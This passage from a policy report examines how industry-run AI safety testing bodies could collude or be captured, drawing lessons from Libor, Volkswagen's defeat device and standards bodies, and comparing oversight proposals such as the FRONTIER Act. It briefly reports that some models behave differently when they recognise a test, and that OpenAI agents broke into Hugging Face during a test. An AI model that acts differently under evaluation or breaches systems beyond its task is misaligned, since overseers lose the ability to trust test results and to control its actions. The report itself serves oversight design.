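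The outside analysts were therefore right that something was wrong, but the identical quotes suggested a different problem from the one investigators found. The *Journal*'s comparison pointed to the artificially low quotes, which Barclays' managers ordered without needing an agreement with other banks. The CFTC's announcement describes no pact among all 16 banks to submit the same figure in 2006. The settlements with banks also proved less about individuals than they seemed to. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries.

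*Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) later examined quotes from 2001 to 2012. It found stronger signs of manipulation at the banks that regulators eventually punished, and the signs disappeared at all banks after investigations began in 2010. This supports the use of screens, although the researchers already knew where to look for manipulation.

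A screen for AI safety tests would have far less data than one for bank rates. Sixteen banks quoting every working day produce about 4,000 figures a year for a single rate. Six developers that each release a model every month and run four joint tests on it would produce 288. False alarms are another problem. Suppose a screen checks 200 sets of test results, four of which are tainted. If it catches three of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sets, it will flag about 13 sets, of which about 10 will be honest.

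### The Volkswagen road tests

Repeating a measurement requires less theory than running a screen. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, asked for road tests of European diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by the West Virginia University centre that ran the tests (CAFEE, 2019). The project cost about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

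For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up mountain roads. They compared the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust with the legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory result | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
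| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in hilly country |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The official checks had missed this. Carmakers ran most of the tests on cars in use themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory checked only a few dozen vehicles a year. Those checks also used the standard driving pattern that Volkswagen's software recognised. A later version of the software also used the steering wheel to detect tests, because the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers.

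The road tests could not show why the results differed, and Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars. Regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than 18 months its employees gave false technical reasons, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Regulators ran more tests, asked more precise questions and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. The company admitted using the defeat device two weeks later.

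The discovery therefore required an independent measurement, a regulator with the power to block sales, and an insider. Road tests would have been much less useful against the diesel cartel, because a car that only just meets the limit also passes on the road.

Researchers can retest a released AI model through an ordinary customer account, much as the university tested cars that anyone could buy. They should vary the questions and the setting, since a developer that knows the official test could prepare the model for it. Some models act differently when they recognise a test, even though nobody trained them to, so a gap between a model's behaviour in the official test and in everyday use does not prove cheating.

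### A protocol for AI testing bodies

The protocol below is inferred from banking, stock trading and car emissions. No AI testing body is known to use it, and nobody has tried it on AI data. A public institute or a group of academics could run it if it had no financial ties to the members.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch just inside a safety threshold | Developers improved their safeguards until the models really passed | A count of all attempts, and new tests of the saved models with fresh questions |
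| Several developers change their thresholds at once | New research, a new law or a common deadline | Dated drafts showing each developer's reasons before and after contact with the others |
| The body drops a test after poor results | The test was faulty or out of date | The judgement of experts who have not seen the scores, and records of who proposed the change |
| The body finds less danger than a public institute | Different versions, safeguards, tools or computing power | Both teams run both tests on the same saved model |

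A testing body might count a model as dangerous if it scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill. Over two years, 24 published scores might fall within five points of that threshold, 19 below it and five above. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 300 times. Investigators could then repeat the test on the 19 models that passed. If 15 of them now score above 50%, the developers probably ran the test several times and published only the most favorable results, as they could on Chatbot Arena. Each developer could have done this alone, so the evidence would point to collusion only if, for example, the body's records showed that its members had agreed not to count attempts.

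Simultaneous rule changes are harder to interpret at present because the six signatories of the White House Accord share a publicly known January deadline for their minimum internal standards. They may all change their rules in the same week to meet it, in which case investigators would learn more from the drafts than from the timing.

Suppose the body retires six of its 30 tests, and five of the six are among the eight on which members did worst. If tests were retired at random, this would happen less than once in 400 times, but the choice is never random, and a hard new test may contain more mistakes than an old one. Experts can review all 30 tests without seeing the scores and say which ones they would drop. If they would keep the five, the body has to give a better reason for dropping them.

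When a public institute finds a model more dangerous than the industry-run body does, the two teams should exchange tests. If both teams find the model dangerous on the institute's test, the disagreement comes from the tests, and experts can judge which is closer to real attacks. If the body's staff get lower scores than the institute's staff on the same test and model, the body may be running the test carelessly or too gently.

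Investigators should fix their criteria before they see any data. If they check four signals every three months and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time they check a signal, they have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a risk of 0.5% per check, the chance falls to about 8%, but they will miss more real cases. Members that know the criteria can adapt, for instance by spreading their scores further below the threshold, so investigators should keep some retests unannounced.

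A signal that passes these checks still does not prove an agreement. Outside researchers cannot demand emails or question employees under oath, so they should then give their data to a competition authority that can.

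## Governance rules that reduce the risk

Retests and leniency usually expose a side agreement only after it has done harm. A testing body's rules can make such an agreement harder to reach and leave better evidence if members reach one anyway. Each rule below addresses a failure seen in another industry. No AI testing body is known to have tried them together, so the case for them is inferred from how brokers, boiler makers and carmakers behaved.

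### A board majority without ties to the members

The NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority of votes on its board, and the NASD did not act against the dealers' pricing custom for years. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA, the NASD's successor, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. It proposes a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI with a similar public majority of two or three seats.

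Thomas's earlier version, published in April, gave every member company its own seat. He now wants the companies to jointly elect a smaller number of governors. A company that needs its rivals' votes will find it harder to push through a rule that favours only itself.

Public governors with a narrow majority can lose control of a board without anyone breaking a rule. If two of FINRA's 12 public governors regularly sided with the industry's 10, the industry would win those votes 12 to 10. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests shift over the years and pull the board away from public priorities. A body could reduce this risk by checking its governors' investments, grants and job offers every year, not only when they join.

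Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones, because he wants people whom the whole industry respects. But on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could then block anyone who had criticised them too sharply. A weaker version would let the industry governors publish their objections but leave the decision to the independent governors.

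The main drawback of an independent majority is a loss of expertise. Demis Hassabis suggested a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. However, many leading experts own shares in a developer or used to work for one. Thomas thinks governors mainly need judgement and skill at adversarial oversight, since the staff would draft the rules and run the tests. If he is right, the body could recruit retired judges or accident investigators, who are less likely to have ties to an AI company.

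The evidence for this rule is suggestive at best. The NASD gave outsiders a majority on its board shortly before new SEC rules changed how dealers displayed their prices, so nobody can say how much the new board helped narrow spreads.

### Balanced committees, notice and appeals

Boards seldom write standards themselves. In the boiler case, two men on a subcommittee turned customers against a competitor's product without the board's knowledge.

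The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write many American standards, has requirements meant to prevent such abuse. Anyone materially affected must be able to take part. An accredited organisation must announce new work publicly, respond to objections and offer an appeal. For safety standards, no single interest category, such as producers or users, should normally hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body.

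On a committee of 12, the developers would therefore get four seats. They could still gain control if the other eight seats went to companies that depend on them. For example, Amazon might claim a seat as a user of Anthropic's models, although it is also a major investor in Anthropic. The body should assign members to categories by their financial ties, not by the titles they choose.

A limit of one third would not have been enough in the conduit dispute, because the 230 people whom the steel companies recruited cast only about 29% of the 784 votes. Requiring at least a year's membership before voting would have kept them out. Official replies about what a standard means, like the one in the boiler case, need the same protection as new standards, so nobody with a stake in the answer should draft the question or the reply.

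These procedures take time, and a standard that needs two years of comments will be out of date before it takes effect. Thomas's April proposal would let minor changes, such as updated benchmarks, take effect at once and let the public agency suspend them later. A developer could abuse this by presenting a lower threshold as a technical update. The staff could check for this by running some earlier models on both versions of the test. If a model that failed the old version passes the new one, the change should go through the full procedure.

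### Seats for public-interest groups

In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, a way to make capture harder by having a public-interest group join the regulator and the company. The group gets the same information as the regulator and takes part in negotiations between the other two. If the regulator does not enforce the law, the group has the same right to go to court as the regulator.

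A company that wants a lenient decision then has to win over the group as well as the regulator. The right to go to court matters because a group that can only complain is easy to ignore. The consumer group that objected to the end of the carmakers' smog decree had no seat on any industry committee, but it could take its objection to a judge who had the power to act on it.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom previously advised American security and standards agencies on AI, also want seats reserved for public-interest organisations and allied governments. They would protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Their main reason is that they expect people at home and abroad not to trust the judgement of a body that measures only the dangers companies and security agencies worry about. The reserved seats would also address the industry's weak interest in harms that affect users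 one at a time.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies can capture the group too. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but felt they could not sign it without risking relationships or future funding. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his conclusion that Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem". Hendrycks had signed the statement himself and named none of the groups, so this is an allegation by an interested critic.

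The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Even if the article is right about the money, an indirect tie through a donor is not evidence that anyone influenced METR's findings. The tie does illustrate how closely connected the field is, and why a rule against payments from developers may miss some dependence.

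Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that groups compete for the oversight role, so that one that grew too friendly with the industry could lose its place to a rival. This works only if the rivals have different backers. If three overseers each have a 50% chance of keeping quiet about a bad result and decide independently, all three will keep quiet 12.5% of the time. If one donor funds all three and each is afraid to offend it, the figure could be close to 50%.

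Giving representatives full information is also the hardest part of tripartism to apply to AI, because some test results could help someone build a weapon. Representatives would need security checks and would have to keep those details secret, but they should still be free to say that they disagreed with a decision. A group could also oppose every compromise to win attention, which is a reason to give it a vote but no veto.

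### Freedom to be safer, and silence about release plans

An AI testing body's charter should let every member exceed any standard and tell customers and regulators when it does. The German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks would have broken the rule that members may exceed a standard. The modified American smog judgment of 1982 and the European Commission's guidelines on sustainability standards both protect part of this freedom. The rule places almost no burden on honest members, although some developers may make exaggerated safety claims that the body will have to check.

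Members can still privately promise not to use a written right. But they can no longer excuse themselves by saying they were only following the standard, and an employee who is told to conceal a better safety result can cite the right.

Release plans should stay confidential, because competitors who know each other's launch dates can slow down without fear of being beaten to market. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any joint project narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive business information and make their own decisions. Hanley and Rao oppose an antitrust exemption, but their article partly covers how to structure safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership.

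A joint testing body could reveal release plans even if nobody mentions them. Under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, so anyone who saw the list of models awaiting tests would learn roughly when each competitor planned to launch. Thomas proposes that developers lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. Those employees should not see the list, and the testing staff should not report to anyone who still works for a member company.

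Thomas also wants each developer to name a safety officer. These officers would form a committee that could warn the board directly about new risks, which could help an engineer whose managers ignore a danger. The committee would also give competitors a regular private meeting, so it needs the same limits as every other committee.

### Minutes, a monitor and publication by default

The rules described so far are hard to enforce unless someone records what members say to each other. The minutes should show who proposed each change, the reason given, the objections and the votes. The body should also keep the drafts and ban the use of disappearing messages for its business.

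An independent monitor could attend any meeting without notice and report to the public agency instead of the board. The 1996 settlement with Nasdaq's dealers used a similar method, but those firms had already been accused of price fixing. Members of a new AI body, who haven't been accused of anything, may find a monitor insulting. But the same rules would also protect them if a customer later accused them of conspiracy, because a good record can show that a decision was honest.

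Members can still talk privately outside monitored meetings, and some will speak less freely when a monitor is present. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, keeps its inspections confidential so that people will speak openly. An AI body could promptly publish its decisions, votes and reasons, but let only the monitor and the public agency see the full discussion. Engineers could then admit mistakes without making them public, and members could not hide those admissions from the monitor or the agency.

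The body should publish test results unless somebody can justify withholding them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories defined before there is a classified finding, because national-security secrecy tends to expand when its limits are undefined. The body also needs to report how uncertain its results are. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the science of testing these models is immature, and they prefer certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring to relying on a score from one day.

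Certifying processes has the same drawback as the later audits under Responsible Care, which did not show whether a company polluted less. The public therefore also needs some direct results, even if they are provisional.

### A public agency that can change rules and order tests

Thomas expects that members without outside pressure will write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power industry's standards body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from the rules of the organisations it supervises. Thomas would let the AI agency set members a deadline for writing a rule, and write the rule itself if they failed to respond adequately.

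The agency should also decide who has to join, since members could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves. Thomas would initially require any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to join, and would let the agency replace this threshold with a test of what models can do. Foreign companies would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. The agency would directly oversee companies that deploy open-weight models. This would keep competitors from writing the rules for those companies but would also leave them without a vote.

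An agency's power to order tests matters as much as its power to change rules. An agency that sees only what the members show it would not find a problem like the one in Volkswagen's diesel cars. It should be able to order an independent test of any model it chooses, including one that a developer uses only internally.

Thomas would fund his organisation through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. A 0.1% levy on a hypothetical $300 billion of computing would raise $300 million, enough for about 300 engineers at his benchmark of $1 million each per year. Thomas argues that the levy would dilute any single developer's influence, but it would do so only partly, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The legal duty to pay is a stronger protection, since a company could not withdraw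 its money after a bad report.

### The proposals compared

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal oversight in June 2026, and Google's followed FINRA's structure. Hassabis published his version in July. A few days later, Bloomberg reported (in an article reprinted by Claims Journal) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Bloomberg did not specify which tests the regulator would require, who would pay or what role the SEC would play.

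The system that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Google would begin with voluntary tests for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part before they could release a model in the United States. A voluntary start lets the testing body correct mistakes while little depends on its judgement. It also lets companies shape the tests before the law makes them compulsory, so someone other than the members should decide when the process works well enough to be required.

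Thomas's plan is more detailed and would require legislation. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a better board can solve the conflict of interest, and would separate three tasks that the other plans combine. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards, and AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

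This separation would make it harder for a company to use its funding to influence a safety threshold. It could be hard to finance, because foundations that support AI safety may also have ties to the companies, and governments have so far spent little. But writing standards is much cheaper than running tests. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), an older proposal by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, called for a body of developers and outside evaluators from several countries. It was meant to address a lack of variety among evaluators, poor division of the work and bad incentives. An international body might win more trust from allied governments than an American one, but evaluators that belong to the same organisation as the companies they test also depend on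 those companies' goodwill within it.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects to the whole approach on constitutional grounds. The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution requires the president to appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, and allows simpler procedures for lesser officials only if Congress agrees. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but they were not appointed under these procedures. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, so this is an advocate's position, not a court's ruling.

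Thomas's plan requires the agency to approve every rule, which addresses a related objection that private organisations may not make binding law. This does not fully answer Morgan, who also objects to private enforcement. A safer design would let the private body run tests and recommend penalties but leave the binding decision to properly appointed officials. It would be slower, and the officials would need enough knowledge to disagree with the recommendation. SAFA, the planned standards body, largely avoids the problem because it would not exercise public power, but for the same reason it could not force anyone to join.

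### Audit laws that need no consortium

A legislature can also require developers to hire outside auditors directly, without a joint body of competitors. Illinois did this in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Such a law gives developers fewer reasons to meet and fewer decisions to make together, but they can still influence the auditors they hire.

California's SB 813, as Thomas described it in April 2026, would create a public commission to set standards and license independent verification organisations. Developers that chose to be verified would receive some protection from liability. Thomas objects that companies would have no direct role in setting the standards, so the commission would lack their knowledge, but limiting their role also helps guard against capture. Voluntary verification is more worrying, because careless companies may be the most eager for protection from lawsuits, and verifiers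 competing for their business may become more lenient.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, limited their financial ties to the companies they audited, and let people report misconduct. A public register helps customers and investigators find out who audited a model and whether anyone has complained. Bills that had not become law when California's two-year session ended in 2026 must be reintroduced.

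California may soon go further. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended placing independent monitors inside AI companies and giving the state power to limit the use of AI to build better AI and to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations starting in January.

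The main federal audit bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough.

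The second check addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, which can confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan was bad. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far, partly because it avoids writing technical details into law. But developers would apparently still choose and pay their verifiers. If only a few verifiers qualify, they could also delay developers or charge high prices. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the verifier market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence.

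Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes public reports on new models, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, public safety and several other reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A single 30-day violation would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue at most 0.06% of that revenue, so the threat of bad publicity or an emergency order may matter more.

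The July version would also have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on third-party audits, transparency and incident reports. This could have blocked stricter audit laws in states such as Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that no full text had been released.

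In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. That may improve the chances of an audit law, but President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted measures that might slow the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026).

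### When the public supervisor is weak or captured

Many of these rules depend on a public agency, and agencies can fail in the same ways as private bodies. The SEC took decades to act on practices that its own staff had described in 1963. A company that cannot control an industry body's board may try to influence the officials who oversee that body.

Political control is another danger. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator controlled by the White House and prefers independent standards and audits. Thomas partly shares this concern, because a president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and thinks independence has to come from the private board. Two events in 2026 give the concern some support. The government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model through informal negotiations. In November,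 according to Lau and colleagues, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive while his administration was responsible for policing the company's chip sales to China.

Politics can still affect a private board, because a hostile supervising agency can reject its rules or cut its budget. Thomas would limit the agency's changes to subjects listed in the law and require it to give reasons, invite public comment and defend its decisions in court. These limits would also slow down a good agency, so the law should allow a quick temporary order in an emergency.

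Money is the more immediate problem. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million in funding for CAISI, the government's testing centre. At Thomas's benchmark, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about that federal bill. An agency with strong legal powers but few experts will have to ask developers what its test results mean, which brings back the dependence on developers for information that makes capture easy.

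*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for improving the government's ability to understand the automation of AI research, but warns against a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. These aims are compatible if the government funds its own testers before giving an industry body any public power.

Lawmakers can also miss a problem without pressure from companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

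No supervisor is reliable enough to depend on alone, so several should be able to act on the same evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and seek penalties, and a court could review emergency orders. If a federal agency ignored a dangerous result, a state could still pursue it. Companies dislike overlapping authorities because they must satisfy all of them. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued for one consistent national standard, partly because differing state rules are hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A shared reporting form would reduce this burden while leaving each authority free to investigate.

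Some proposals would give government a larger role. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that a federal agency write the standards, that government and independent experts test models continuously, and that developers pass an independent audit before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Australia announced in November that it would create a regulator and require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither plan had become law by early December.

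### Three designs checked against the rules

The table compares SAFA with Thomas's supervised organisation and with direct public testing of the kind Cantwell proposes. "Unknown" means nothing reliable is public, and "not specified" means the published proposal does not settle the point. SAFA's founders have not published a charter, so the many unknowns in its column do not show that its rules will be weak.

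| Rule | SAFA, as planned | Supervised organisation | Direct public testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board majority without ties to developers | Unknown | Yes, by two or three seats | No industry board, but officials answer to politicians |
| Balanced committees, notice and appeals | Unknown | Public comment and appeals, but balance not specified | Usual for federal rules, but details not specified |
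| Public-interest seats with full information | Unknown | No reserved seats specified | Not specified |
| Right to exceed the standard | Unknown | Not specified | Normal for a legal minimum |
| Limits on exchanging release plans | Unknown | Not specified | Less necessary, since companies report to officials |
| Independent monitor and minutes | Unknown | The agency can examine the body, but minutes not specified | Public-records law, with exceptions |
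| Publication by default | Unknown | Not specified for test results | Serious risks disclosed, but full results not specified |
| Public agency can change the rules | No, under the reported plan | Yes | Yes, the agency writes them |
| Public agency can order tests | No, under the reported plan | Through rules it approves or writes | Yes, if the law passes |
| Guaranteed access to models | Unknown | Yes, including models used only internally | Yes, for qualified testers |
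| Secure funding | Industry money likely, but terms unknown | Levy with legal limits | Depends on Congress |
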